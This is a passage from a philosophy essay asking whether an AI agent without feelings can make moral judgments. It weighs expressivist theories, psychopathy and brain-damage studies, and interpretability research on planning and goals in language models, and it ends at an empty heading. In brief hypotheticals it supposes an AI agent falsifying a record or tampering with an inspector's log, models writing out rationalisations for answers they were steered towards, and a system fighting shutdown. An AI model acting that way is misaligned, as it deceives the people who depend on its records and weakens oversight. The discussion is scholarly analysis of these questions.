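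Expressivists cannot simply adopt Chalmers's description, though, because he explains a Vulcan's motivation by her judgment that a goal is important, and that is the kind of judgment expressivists are trying to explain. A Vulcan can judge something important if doing so is a kind of planning. If it is a kind of feeling, there could be no Vulcans of the sort Chalmers describes. The example therefore makes it easy to imagine a moral judge without feeling, but does not show that such a judge is possible.

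Chalmers asks whether Vulcans have moral status, that is, whether they matter morally for their own sake. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive. *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020) distinguishes the question of moral status from whether anything in a Vulcan's life is good or bad for her. We can't infer from either answer whether she can disapprove of anything. A newborn baby has moral status but makes no moral judgments, and a Vulcan might make them even if nothing were good or bad for her.

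Vulcans also differ from zombies, which in philosophy are exact physical duplicates of people with no conscious experience. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, describes zombies that give to charity, betray their friends and apologise just as people do. Because a zombie works exactly as a person does, it has states that play the role of guilt and anger, and it is affectless only in the weak sense. A Vulcan shows no anger and is closer to being affectless in the strong sense, although she is conscious. Current language models are probably not conscious, so a conclusion about Vulcans may not carry over to them. (Chalmers is willing to allow, for the sake of argument, that zombies can have desires of the kind that do not depend on feeling.)

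### Radioman and the case for pleasure

Smithies makes the most developed case for the pleasure theory in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*. He first repairs the simple version, which fails in cases like Charlotte's. She wants to see a game of bossaball, but only while she doesn't know whether she will get the chance. She loses interest as soon as she believes she will. She has the desire, but believing it satisfied would not please her. Smithies therefore proposes that to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure in it when one *imagines* it, or displeasure when one imagines its absence.

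Smithies's best argument uses a character invented by Warren Quinn. Radioman is in a state that makes him turn on any radio he sees is off. He does not want to hear news, music or anything else. Smithies assumes that wanting something for its own sake always gives a person some reason to pursue it. Radioman has no reason to turn on radios, even when he has no reason not to, so he does not want to turn them on. According to Smithies, he lacks this desire because he takes no pleasure in the thought of a radio playing. Pleasure is more than a sensation, because to feel pleasure in something is also to evaluate it favourably. This evaluation is how a desire can make an action sensible from the person's own point of view.

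The date checker resembles Radioman, who is disposed to turn on radios but sees nothing good in doing so. If the AI agent's opposition to backdating is the same kind of disposition, its reply to the manager expresses a compulsion in moral language. This is a serious worry for expressivists, because someone who makes a moral judgment should be able to make sense of her disapproval from her own point of view.

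Smithies's other examples do less to show that feeling is necessary. Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers are rooted to the ground and have no dispositions to behave in any way, but they hope for sunshine and would be pleased to get it. This example shows at most that a being can want things without being disposed to act. David Lewis imagined a madman who feels pain as we do but whose pain has different effects. In Smithies's version, the pain moves him to keep his hand over the flame, and Smithies thinks he still wants the pain to stop. The moral counterpart would be a clerk whose indignation at false records moved him only to falsify more of them. It would be strange to call this a clear case of moral disapproval, at least for expressivists who hold that moral judgments move people to act accordingly.

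The two sides also disagree about what some experiments on rats show. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found that rats with raised dopamine run faster towards sugary food but lick their lips no more often when they eat it. Rats with depleted dopamine may starve unless someone feeds them, though they show the usual signs of pleasure when fed. Chalmers cites this work as evidence that wanting can occur without liking. Smithies replies that the rats with raised dopamine are like Radioman, because they are motivated to get the food without wanting it. The experiments cannot settle which state should be called "wanting", but both philosophers accept that motivation and pleasure can each occur without the other.

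That may be all an expressivist needs. Smithies discusses Fred Feldman's example of a man who does his duty for its own sake and takes no pleasure in it or in the thought of it. Smithies thinks the man has no desire to do his duty but does it because he believes it is right. Expressivists would describe his state of mind differently, perhaps as a plan or a policy. But if people can be motivated without desire in Smithies's sense, a theory of desire alone cannot show that plans and policies require feeling.

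### What would make Radioman's behaviour sensible

A functionalist, who defines mental states by their functional roles, can explain why Radioman's behaviour makes no sense without mentioning pleasure. His urge is isolated from everything else he thinks and cares about. Suppose he turned on radios because the local station broadcasts flood warnings and he wanted his neighbours to hear them. His behaviour would make sense even if he took no pleasure in it. Chalmers similarly argues that Vulcans differ from Radioman because they act for ends they consider important.

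Smithies can ask what makes those ends sensible. If Radioman wants his neighbours to be safe only in the sense that he is disposed to protect them, this desire is just a larger brute urge of the same kind. He must eventually reach something he wants for its own sake, and Smithies thinks that only pleasure can make that desire sensible. Chalmers replies that the same regress threatens mathematical beliefs, which people justify by other beliefs. If some of these beliefs can stand without further support, or if they can support one another, the same might be true of judgments about what is important.

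A functionalist should challenge the idea that only pleasure can stop the regress. Smithies thinks pleasure can stop it because pleasure evaluates its object. But *Pleasure and Desire* explains pleasure's role in decisions and learning by the information it carries about what is good or bad for an animal's survival and reproduction. An unfelt state might carry similar information, rank the options and change as the being learned more. If evaluating consists in playing that role, the unfelt state would evaluate things too. Smithies would deny this because he thinks that no functional role captures felt pleasure, and therefore that none captures desire. The disagreement is then about whether a being can evaluate something without feeling anything about it. Radioman does not settle this, since he neither evaluates nor feels.

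The functionalist has another reply, which seems stronger because it does not depend on who is right about desire. Expressivists introduced a conative state to move people to act, to put them in disagreement, and to explain why it is inconsistent to think an act both wrong and not wrong. Two beings without feeling could have plans for the same record that cannot both succeed, and neither could coherently combine its plan with the opposite one. Feeling does not seem to contribute to any of this. So the functionalist can accept Smithies's use of "desire" and say that moral judgment requires something else. This reply helps theories like Schroeder's, and Gibbard's account of "ought", but not accounts on which disapproval includes indignation or a judge's norms must govern her own guilt.

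### Véliz's argument about valuing

Véliz concludes that neither algorithms nor moral zombies are moral agents. She argues that a being that feels nothing cannot value anything, and so cannot act for moral reasons. Suppose a zombie is standing on a woman's foot. She asks it to move because it is hurting her, and it does. Véliz doubts that the zombie has responded to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain and does not know what pain is like. She does not require a moral agent to have felt every kind of pain, because someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. But she thinks the "values" of an AI that has never felt anything are only items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights.

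Véliz is probably right that an agent without feeling would be missing something. It could know that people avoid pain, cry out from it and remember it for years, and still not know how bad it is to be in pain. That could make it a poor judge of how much suffering would justify a lie, but it would still be making judgments. Backdating is wrong partly because it deceives people, and one can understand that without having been hurt. Véliz can conclude that the agent is unable to value anything only if she also claims that valuing is a matter of feeling, which expressivists such as Gibbard deny.

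Véliz considers the objection that a being is a moral agent if it functions as one. She replies that engineers may never build a full functional equivalent of a human moral agent, because rules are only proxies for moral reasons. A program that avoids making people cry, for example, would fail to vaccinate children. She also fears that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who build and use them will escape blame. The first reply is a prediction about engineering and the second is about the consequences of attributing agency wrongly, so neither shows that a system that did function as a moral judge would fail to make moral judgments.

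Some of her evidence is also out of date. She wrote that we can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only program it. Her examples included chess programs and software that finds customers for low-quality colleges. People can now give a language-model agent a reason in ordinary words and see it change what it does, although whether the agent treats the words *as* a reason is still an open question.

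Véliz's case is stronger on responsibility, which is her main concern. She argues that we cannot punish a being that feels and values nothing, and that "punishing" a robot would only be for show. But a being can make moral judgments without being fully responsible for what it does. A six-year-old can think lying is wrong, though we would not hold her as responsible as an adult. If the agent judged backdating wrong and entered the false date anyway on the manager's orders, we could still blame the manager, and perhaps the developers.

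Another argument concerns accountability and does not depend on feeling. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, holds that language models undertake no commitments, however capable they become. In his view, undertaking a commitment means occupying a position in a practice where others can challenge you and you bear the consequences. This may explain why the agent's "That would be wrong" does not bind it as a colleague's promise binds the colleague. But having an attitude does not require occupying such a position. For example, a castaway whom nobody will ever call to account can still disapprove of what the ship's owners did.

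### Whether attitudes need consciousness to be about anything

John Searle makes a more sweeping argument, that a state can be about something in its own right only if consciousness is involved. The ink in the inspection record is about a particular day only because people read it that way. On Searle's view, the patterns inside the agent are like the ink. We may interpret them as opposition to backdating, but apart from our interpretation they are not about anything. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) notes that he would deny mental states to language models for this reason. Strawson applies the same idea to desire, arguing that a being must be conscious to want anything in particular.

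If this argument works, it rules out the agent's beliefs as well as its desires. The agent would then have no view about when the inspection took place, and cognitivists would also have to conclude that its reply expresses no judgment. The argument would not apply to Vulcans, because they are conscious. It therefore gives expressivists no reason to prefer feelings to plans.

*Three frameworks* notes that psychologists routinely explain people's behaviour by unconscious attitudes and motives, and study the minds of insects without assuming that insects are conscious. It calls belief and desire "shallow" concepts, meaning that whether a being has them depends relatively little on how it is built. A defender of Searle can answer that unconscious motives belong to people who are otherwise conscious. Chalmers mentions the related view that only conscious beings can have desires, even unconscious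 ones, and says it rests on contestable claims about the mind.

Other theories of content don't require consciousness. According to some, a state is about whatever it causally depends on in the right way. According to others, its content comes from its function, though some of these theories still exclude current machines because they require the function to have evolved. The comparison with ink also seems weak. Suppose the agent has a state that arises when someone asks for a false date, leads it to refuse, and goes away if it learns that the date was correct. Ink does nothing like this. A defender of Searle can still say that the state is about nothing, but would then need to explain why it is so useful to describe the agent as responding to falsehood in particular.

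### Goals that matter to the system itself

The Go-playing program AlphaGo chooses moves that help it win, but few people think it cares about winning. *Desire homuncularism* develops a late suggestion of Daniel Dennett's to explain why. It proposes that a system really cares about something only if its parts have simpler cares of their own. A company goes on pursuing profit when it replaces an employee, whereas a volunteer club's aims shift when members join or leave, because those aims are made up of what the members want. On this view, living bodies are like the club, because their parts actively keep themselves and one another going. The proposal does not require biology, so an artificial system could in principle have the same structure.

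The argument also relies on how easily a system can be tricked. False numbers in a spreadsheet might satisfy a company that pursues only profit, whereas one would have to fool each member of the club separately. Large language models may resemble the company in having detailed models of the world but only thin goals.

Expressivists should accept part of this. Suppose the agent refuses to enter the false date but would readily alter the inspector's log to match that date. The agent is then against mismatches rather than false records. To disapprove of backdating, it must treat tampering with the log as another way of falsifying the record, and check other evidence when it suspects tampering. But this requirement concerns what the agent's attitude is about, and a single goal with the right content could meet it even if none of the agent's parts cared about anything.

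Disapproval does not seem to require a stake in the outcome either. An inspector with a week to live can think it wrong to backdate a record that nobody will consult until next year. Blackburn requires someone who holds a value to protect her *concern*, which is different from protecting herself, and people sometimes give up their lives for what they value. *Desire homuncularism* gives two reasons why real caring matters. A system that really cares may have interests of its own, which bears on its moral status, and it may fight harder against being shut down, which bears on how dangerous it is. A system could lack both those interests and the will to fight and still be against false records.

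## People who judge without the usual feeling or motivation

Philosophers can only appeal to intuition about what imaginary beings such as Vulcans and zombies could judge, but some real people call acts wrong while apparently having little of the usual feeling or motivation. If these people are making moral judgments, then moral judgments may not require the attitudes that expressivists say they express.

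### Amoralists and the listless

Suppose a maintenance clerk agrees that backdating a safety record is wrong. He can explain why, and he applies the word "wrong" to new cases as reliably as his colleagues. But he doesn't care, and he would backdate a record for a free lunch. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist. Björnsson and McPherson give as examples Plato's Thrasymachus and people who used to care about morality but have become listless or disillusioned. An inspector with severe depression may still say that backdating is wrong, as she has for twenty years, yet feel no indignation and not bother to report it.

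Both cases threaten motivational internalism, the view that anyone who makes a moral judgment must have some motivation to act on it. Expressivists usually accept a version of this view, whereas a cognitivist can easily say that the clerk has the moral belief but lacks the desire that usually goes with it.

An expressivist can deny that the clerk has made a moral judgment. *Moral Judgment and Emotions* (Swan 2004) explains Michael Smith's view that psychopaths use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense, to mean something like "that is what people say". This reading fits a clerk who merely repeats the office's opinion, but not one who argues that a practice everybody else accepts is wrong, because he cannot mean that people call it wrong. The reading is also implausible for the depressed inspector, who hasn't changed her mind about anything.

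Expressivists can say that the inspector's depression masks her disposition to oppose backdating without removing it. A wine glass packed in foam may survive a fall, but it is still fragile, because it would break without the foam. If depression only masks the inspector's disposition, she should go back to opposing false records when she recovers, without anyone having to persuade her again. Her other motives should also be weak while she is ill. If she also leaves her own bills unpaid and ignores her friends' messages, her illness is probably suppressing motivation in general. This reply doesn't help the occurrent reading of Ayer, on which she makes no moral judgment while she feels nothing.

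The clerk is harder to explain this way, because he is energetic about everything else. Björnsson and McPherson suggest that cynicism can also mask a disposition, and perhaps he would be ashamed if his daughter asked about his work. But if nothing would ever move him, there is no disposition to mask. An expressivist who insists there must be one anyway makes the claim untestable.

### Judges who depend on a community

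Another reply appeals to the clerk's community. Hilary Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he shared it with people who could. Similarly, Björnsson and McPherson say that an unmoved person might count as making moral judgments if he intends to be concerned with the same issue as the normal members of his community. They report that Blackburn briefly made a similar suggestion, that expressivists should look for the attitude behind moral words in how those words are used publicly and set aside differences between individuals.

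The comparison with elms supports the claim that the clerk's *word* means what his colleagues' word means, but it gives less support to the claim that he makes a moral *judgment*. If he lacks the attitude, his judgment must be some other state, perhaps a belief about how an act is evaluated in a practice that other people's attitudes sustain. An expressivist who accepts this gives up the claim that moral judgment consists in having the attitude in the clerk's case, but keeps it for most people.

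If the clerk depends on his community in this way, we should expect a whole community of people like him not to make moral judgments. Björnsson and McPherson describe such a community. Its members classify acts such as fraud and assault as "wrong" out of curiosity, and doing so has never moved them to act. It is much less clear that they think these acts are wrong. Their history also seems to matter. If they had once cared about such acts and then fallen into despair after a plague, we would more readily say that they still thought the acts were wrong.

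Opponents of internalism can insist that the curious community has moral beliefs and is strangely indifferent to them. Intuition about such a remote case can't refute this. But a label that has never influenced what anyone does could just as well mean "disruptive" or "against the old customs", so opponents of internalism would have to explain why it should be translated as "wrong".

### Evidence from psychopathy

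Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of empathy and guilt. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested whether psychopaths distinguish moral rules from conventions. Dolan and Fullam (2010) describe the task in *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders*. It uses eight stories about a school. In the four moral stories, a child hits another child, knocks one over, takes someone's bag or smashes the school piano. In the four conventional ones, a boy wears a skirt, two children talk in class, a child walks out without permission, or a child turns his back on the teacher. Participants say whether each act is all right, how bad it is on a scale from 1 to 10, and why. The experimenter then asks whether it would be all right if the teacher said anybody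 could do it.

Children from about the age of three say that talking in class would then be acceptable but hitting would not. Swan points out that children this young do not seem to understand guilt, shame or contempt. A person could therefore pass the task without accepting norms for guilt, as Gibbard's analysis requires. (Gibbard's answer, according to Björnsson and McPherson, is that young children have "near-moral" concepts.)

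The adult psychopaths in Blair's small sample treated the conventional transgressions like the moral ones, and they mentioned the victims' welfare less often. Blair attributed this to their lack of empathy. Someone untroubled by other people's distress may not see it as a special reason against hitting, so hitting will seem to him merely against the rules. But Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, points out that people who thought all rules were conventions should have said that a teacher could permit hitting, whereas Blair's participants tended to say that a teacher could not even permit talking in class. Blair suggested that these prisoners wanted to seem reformed to improve their chances of release. One might equally conclude that psychopaths think all rules are moral.

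Dolan and Fullam gave the same stories to 115 male offenders, aged 13 to 18, in the north-west of England. They divided the offenders by psychopathy score into groups of 45 (high), 31 (medium) and 39 (low). Under the ordinary rules, the groups did not differ in how well they distinguished the two kinds of transgression. When the teacher gave permission, the high scorers distinguished the two kinds less well than the medium scorers did. Dolan and Fullam call this only a partial replication of the earlier results.

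In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) tried to remove the incentive to look reformed. They told 109 imprisoned offenders that half of the transgressions on a list were wrong whatever the rules said, and asked them to pick out which, so the offenders could not simply condemn everything. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders did, but IQ and some components of the psychopathy score did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to infer that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

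Levy thinks this conclusion is premature, because the offenders had to say what normal people would consider wrong. An anthropologist can learn which acts a society condemns without condemning them herself. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in performance, as one would expect if the offenders were working out how other people use moral words. Levy suspects that many psychopaths are amoralists who have learned this usage but don't believe the judgments. He predicts that if they were asked better questions and had no reason to impress anyone, they would deny that some moral rules bind them.

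Several studies have asked people for their own views. In *Neural correlates of moral and non-moral emotion in female psychopathy*, women in prison rated pictures by how serious a transgression they showed, and the ratings did not correlate significantly with the women's psychopathy scores. But prisoners may still give the respectable answer. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students considered ten moral dilemmas. Those with more psychopathic traits more often said that they *would* do the act with the better overall result, but they were no more likely to call it acceptable. This resembles the amoralist's gap between judging and being moved, though these were students answering hypothetical questions. In an online study reported in *Beyond Trolleyology*, some participants said what they personally found acceptable and others what society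 would accept. The results suggested that psychopathy affects both people's personal standards and their understanding of society's standards, so a test of one is a poor substitute for a test of the other.

Any overall effect of psychopathy on moral judgment seems to be small. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld 2016) is a meta-analysis of 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some studies used dilemmas about harming one person to save several, and others used tasks based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, which typically ask people to rank reasons for a decision. Psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with unusual answers to the dilemmas and 0.10 with unusual reasoning, accounting for roughly 3% and 1% of the variation. The analysis did not cover Blair's task. It also counted sacrificing one person to save several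 as the unusual answer, although consequentialists give that answer for moral reasons. So even a large correlation on the dilemmas would not have shown that psychopaths make no moral judgments.

These results are consistent with expressivism but don't support it. In one of the studies that Marshall and colleagues discuss, Cima and others found that psychopathic offenders answered the dilemmas much as other people did. Cima and others concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. An expressivist will say that psychopaths know only which acts other people condemn, and the offenders' answers fit that description too.

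### Evidence from brain damage

Adults with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region behind and above the eyes, often keep their intelligence and can say what someone ought to do in a hypothetical case, yet they behave irresponsibly in their own lives. Many also lack the slight increase in sweating that emotionally charged pictures produce in other people. In 2003 Adina Roskies argued that these patients are real counterexamples to internalism. She credits them with moral beliefs because they learned moral words before their injuries and still use them correctly. But neither their conduct nor their skin responses suggest that these beliefs motivate them.

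The evidence about motivation is indirect. A weak skin response to a disturbing picture indicates low arousal, but people can be motivated to do something without being aroused. A patient who acts badly may still have a motive to act well that was outweighed by a stronger one.

In 2006 Michael Cholbi disputed the other half of the argument, that the patients have the moral beliefs they profess. He questioned whether we should trust what they say about their own minds. Roskies replied that he could not explain their behaviour without crediting them with moral beliefs. They partly disagree about what believing requires. The patients have moral beliefs if it is enough to assent and to draw sensible inferences, but perhaps not if a moral belief must also influence conduct. An internalist who assumes without argument that it must is assuming what Roskies denies.

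Expressivists can also say that the injury masks the patients' dispositions. Jasser (2017) gives this reply some support in *Motivational Internalism and Normativity*, arguing that the motivational problems in psychopathy and ventromedial damage extend to prudence. For example, a patient might agree that lending his savings to a stranger would be foolish and then lend them. His trouble would then resemble the depressed inspector's, since it would affect practical judgments in general. But he may never recover, so we cannot find out by waiting whether he still has his old disposition.

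An internalist can instead claim only that moral judgments motivate people whose minds are working normally, and the patients are no counterexample to that. But this weaker claim allows a moral judgment to occur without any motivation, so it doesn't support the view that the judgment *is* a motivating state. Gibbard's 1990 theory describes the patients better. It gives two marks of accepting a norm, which are being willing to avow it and being governed by it in action. The patients seem to have the first but have lost much of the second.

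### A being that never had feelings

None of these people is much like a being that has never felt anything. The patients had years of ordinary emotional life before their injuries. Psychopaths grew up among people who got angry with them and expected them to feel guilty, and most have some emotion. Marshall and colleagues mention research on prisoners that compares psychopaths who have high anxiety with those who have low anxiety. So if psychopaths do make moral judgments, the feelings they have may be part of the reason. If they don't, the reason may be their impulsiveness or dishonesty, which an AI system need not share.

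The masking reply is of little use for a being that is affectless in the strong sense, because it has no disposition to feel indignation that could be masked. It could still have a masked disposition to *act*, though. If the AI agent entered the false date because the company had instructed it to obey managers in everything, the instruction might be masking a tendency to refuse.

The community reply looks more promising, because language models learn the word "wrong" from people who mostly care about wrongdoing. The agent's use of the word comes from theirs, unlike the curious community's. But that can't be enough, since the words on a printed sign saying that falsifying records is wrong also come from people who care. Björnsson and McPherson's version requires an intention to be concerned with the same issue as other people, so the agent would need to be capable of intentions. It should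 at least treat its use of "wrong" as open to correction, for instance by reconsidering when someone shows it that nobody was deceived. For the reason Levy gives, sorting Blair's eight stories correctly would be poor evidence of this, since a model trained on human moral talk is well placed to predict what people will say.

Even if the agent met these conditions, belonging to the community would not explain why it refuses to enter the false date. Expressivists normally explain a refusal by the judge's own attitude, but on the community reply the attitude belongs to other people. The agent's disagreement with the manager raises the same problem. If the agent is not against backdating, the manager's attitude clashes only with those of the people from whom the agent learned the word.

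The reply also gives no way to distinguish two agents that learned from the same text and are equally open to correction about the word "wrong". Both tell the manager that backdating would be wrong. One then leaves the record alone, and the other enters the false date whenever a manager asks. They have the same claim to belong to the human moral community, so any difference between their judgments must come from something inside them.

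## Whether language models have desires, intentions and plans

The two agents that say the same thing about backdating but treat the record differently may differ in what they want, intend or plan. Researchers have looked for such states in language models by observing their behavior and by changing their internal activity.

### Bratman's marks of intention

Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, argued that intentions commit people in a way that desires do not. Iwan Williams, who has used Bratman's work to assess language models, explains the difference in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode *Iwan Williams*. Once a clerk intends to finish the maintenance files this afternoon, she has settled what to do, even if she would also like to go home early. She does not keep reopening the question, though a fire alarm would make her reconsider. She has to work out how to finish the files, which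 may include getting a missing log from the inspector. Her intention also rules out conflicting options, so she turns down a dentist's appointment at four.

Williams adds that intentions can concern the distant future and leave details open, as when someone intends to find a well-paid job but has no particular job in mind. He doubts there is always a yes-or-no answer to whether a system has intentions, because a state may have some of these features and lack others.

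Not every expressivist theory requires all these marks. Stevenson's attitudes include mere preferences, so a being can have them without having settled anything. Gibbard's plans and Schroeder's "being for" must rule out their opposites, because both theories use this feature to explain what is wrong with inconsistent moral judgments.

### Representing the world and being disposed to act

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They are confident that the models represent the world, partly because of a model that learned Othello from game transcripts. Every Othello game starts with one of four moves. Researchers left all the games that started with one of those moves out of the training data, and the model played such games just as well as the others, so it could not have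 been reciting games it had memorised.

Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that language models have dispositions to act. Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour, while representationalists hold that it must have internal states that play the right roles. Both views require these states to guide behaviour fairly stably, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for this inconclusive. This leaves even belief unsettled, but it weakens the case for desires and intentions more, since a desire or an intention is largely a matter of the behaviour it leads to.

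Some behaviour suggests that models have aims. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. Mei and others found that an early version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers if it had first played the responder. Coding agents provide stronger evidence. They divide a large job into smaller ones, often list the steps, run tests, and try something else when a test fails. This looks like means-end reasoning, and it can continue over many steps.

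Goldstein and Levinstein also give reasons for caution. They say that current agents start each session from a blank slate, so they do not accumulate beliefs as people do. This need not be true of every agent, since developers can supply one with memory. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite Millière's argument that current training methods produce shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt, rather than real deliberation about norms.

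They worry most about instability. Murray Shanahan and others have pointed out that slightly rewording a question can make a model behave very differently. If the agent refuses to "backdate" a record but agrees to "bring the date into line with the deadline", it seems to object to the word "backdate" rather than to false records.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own aims, so that an agent playing chess need not share any aims with one writing poetry. Or the varied behaviour may serve a single stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and the model may not always say what it believes. Neither reply does much to show that the agent disapproves of false records. The manager could use both wordings in one conversation, and an agent that aimed only to please people would not object to false records in themselves.

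### Planning ahead for a rhyme

Rhyming verse is a good test of whether a language model, which produces one token at a time, plans ahead. A writer who doesn't think about the rhyme until the last word will often get stuck. In 2025, Lindsey and others gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." They found activity that seemed to stand for "rabbit" before the model began the second line. When they suppressed it, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, so the planned word had affected the words leading up to it as well as the rhyme.

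In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for the same ability in 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They chose ten families of rhyming words and used another model to write 105 first lines for each. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they calculated its average activations at the end of first lines with each rhyme, took the difference and multiplied it by 1.5. They added the result at a single token at the end of a first line, then let the model write the second line.

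In most of the models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally produced the right one, but it worked much less well in a few of the models that were worst at rhyming. For example, after a line ending in "a bird's wing", one model wrote of soaring above "where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "bathed in a golden light".

Maar and colleagues also tested whether the planned rhyme affected the words before it. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the models complete what was left. All the models produced a word with the planned rhyme more often than chance would predict, even though the line it was meant to rhyme with was gone. The experimenters found a similar effect when models answered questions. When they steered a model from an answer like "eye" towards one like "heart", it wrote "a" more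 often and "an" less often before the noun.

This is planning in a modest sense. An internal state represents a later word and shapes the words leading up to it, and changing that state changes both the later word and the words before it. It is less clear whether models keep to such plans the way people keep to intentions. Maar and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote out reasoning that supported it. The models had apparently settled on the answer before they began to reason. But a sensible person gives up an intention when reasoning reveals a problem with it, so the models' behaviour looks more like rationalisation than commitment.

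Williams considered the rhyming experiments together with research on *function vectors*. If a prompt contains "rich, poor, young, old, up", a model will usually continue with "down". Researchers can isolate a pattern in its activations that represents the task (here, giving opposites) and leads the model to perform it. According to Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Williams concluded that these patterns and the states behind the rhymes direct behaviour, can be abstract, and can concern words at least ten tokens ahead. He found less evidence of commitment. After a model has apparently chosen one rhyming word, another suitable word may still influence the line, whereas an intention should have settled the choice. Williams thinks that if these states are intentions, they are intentions in a different sense from ours.

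Function vectors may also be less abstract than they first seemed. Gustaw Opiełka, Hannes Rosenbusch and Claire Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that a concept's vector from open-ended questions is nearly orthogonal (roughly, unrelated) to its vector from multiple-choice questions. By contrast, a person who intends to give the opposite of a word has the same intention whether she is filling in a blank or ticking a box. Opiełka and colleagues also found other patterns that are more stable across formats.

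Friedman and Duede question Williams's conclusion about commitment. They point out that people often have a Plan B and carry out Plan A in a way that leaves Plan B open. A clerk who intends to catch the 5.15 train might walk to the station by a route that passes the bus stop. This is a fair point, but she has still settled on the train and will take the bus only if something goes wrong. To establish that a model has a Plan B, researchers would have to show that it switches to the second word only when the first becomes unsuitable. The switch from "rabbit" to "habit" fits this description, but it is equally consistent with the two words competing until the end.

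### Finding a way across a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested an agent running on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model. The agent received a text map of a square grid and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 squares to 15 by 15, and from open floors to mazes. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the agent's moves were the best available, compared with 78.7% on the largest. Rotating the grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, which suggests that the agent was responding to the task rather than to the look of particular grids.

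The experimenters then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key first and then reached the goal, so it could treat one thing as a means to another. But when they removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. On grids with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of all runs on these grids, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without a key.

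Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. People get distracted too, but someone who intends to cross a room and can see that there are no locked doors will not usually go out of her way for a key.

They also used probes to reconstruct the model's rough map of each grid, to check whether a bad move might have been sensible given that map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistaken on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Some of these matches will be coincidences, since there are only four possible moves. But the approach is good because it can distinguish an agent that has stopped pursuing its goal from one that is pursuing it with a faulty map.

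The experimenters then tried to predict the agent's next ten moves from its activations. Using activations from just before the model wrote out its reasoning, their best decoder got the first move right 41.5% of the time and the first five all right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get five right about 0.1% of the time, but routes often run straight for several squares, so a decoder could beat that figure without detecting a plan. With activations from after the reasoning, the decoder was better at the next move (66.5%) but worse at sequences of five or more. Reasoning seems to have narrowed the model's focus to the next move.

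It is not yet clear that these apparent plans cause the agent's moves. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they did this in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. The rhyming experiments are therefore better evidence that a model's plan affects what it does, even though the plans in those experiments are much shorter.

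### What internal activity can show

Friedman and Duede doubt that we can tell which attitude a model has by studying its internal activity. One of their examples is Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept, for the purposes of the trial, that her client is innocent without believing it. Belief and acceptance both guide what she says, and both have to be fairly consistent, so detecting a state with these features is not enough to determine which of the two it is. To find out, we would have to see whether the state changes with the evidence or with what is at stake.

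The agent's refusal raises the same difficulty. A state that makes it refuse could be a plan, a preference, or a prediction of what an honest assistant would write. Friedman and Duede recommend studying how a model behaves as its circumstances change, including its training, standing instructions, prompt, tools, and how much of the conversation it has in view. Borrowing a comparison from neuroscience, they say that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. An agent that is against false records should refuse however the manager words his request, even when it has a tool that would make the change easy or when he has been charming throughout a long conversation.

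Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever also think that internal evidence is neither necessary nor sufficient, but they conclude that language models do have desires. Goldstein and Levinstein describe them as arguing directly from the models' ability to answer questions and make suggestions. Friedman and Duede add that Cappelen and Dever rely on a holistic theory of desire with eight typical features, such as being disposed to think the desired thing good. Only two of the eight involve pleasure or pain, so a model that felt nothing might have most of them. Sceptics therefore cannot refute the view by naming a single feature that models lack. But the argument from conversation does not distinguish between the two agents, because they answer questions and make suggestions equally well, even though only one of them leaves the record alone.

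Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) take nearly the opposite view in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, the agent's "That would be wrong" does not mean anything. But the agent could still be against false records even if its words were meaningless. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine a person who sounds out French sentences without knowing the language. We might doubt that the sentences mean anything when he says them, but he clearly has beliefs and desires.

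### Goals from the prompt and characters in a role

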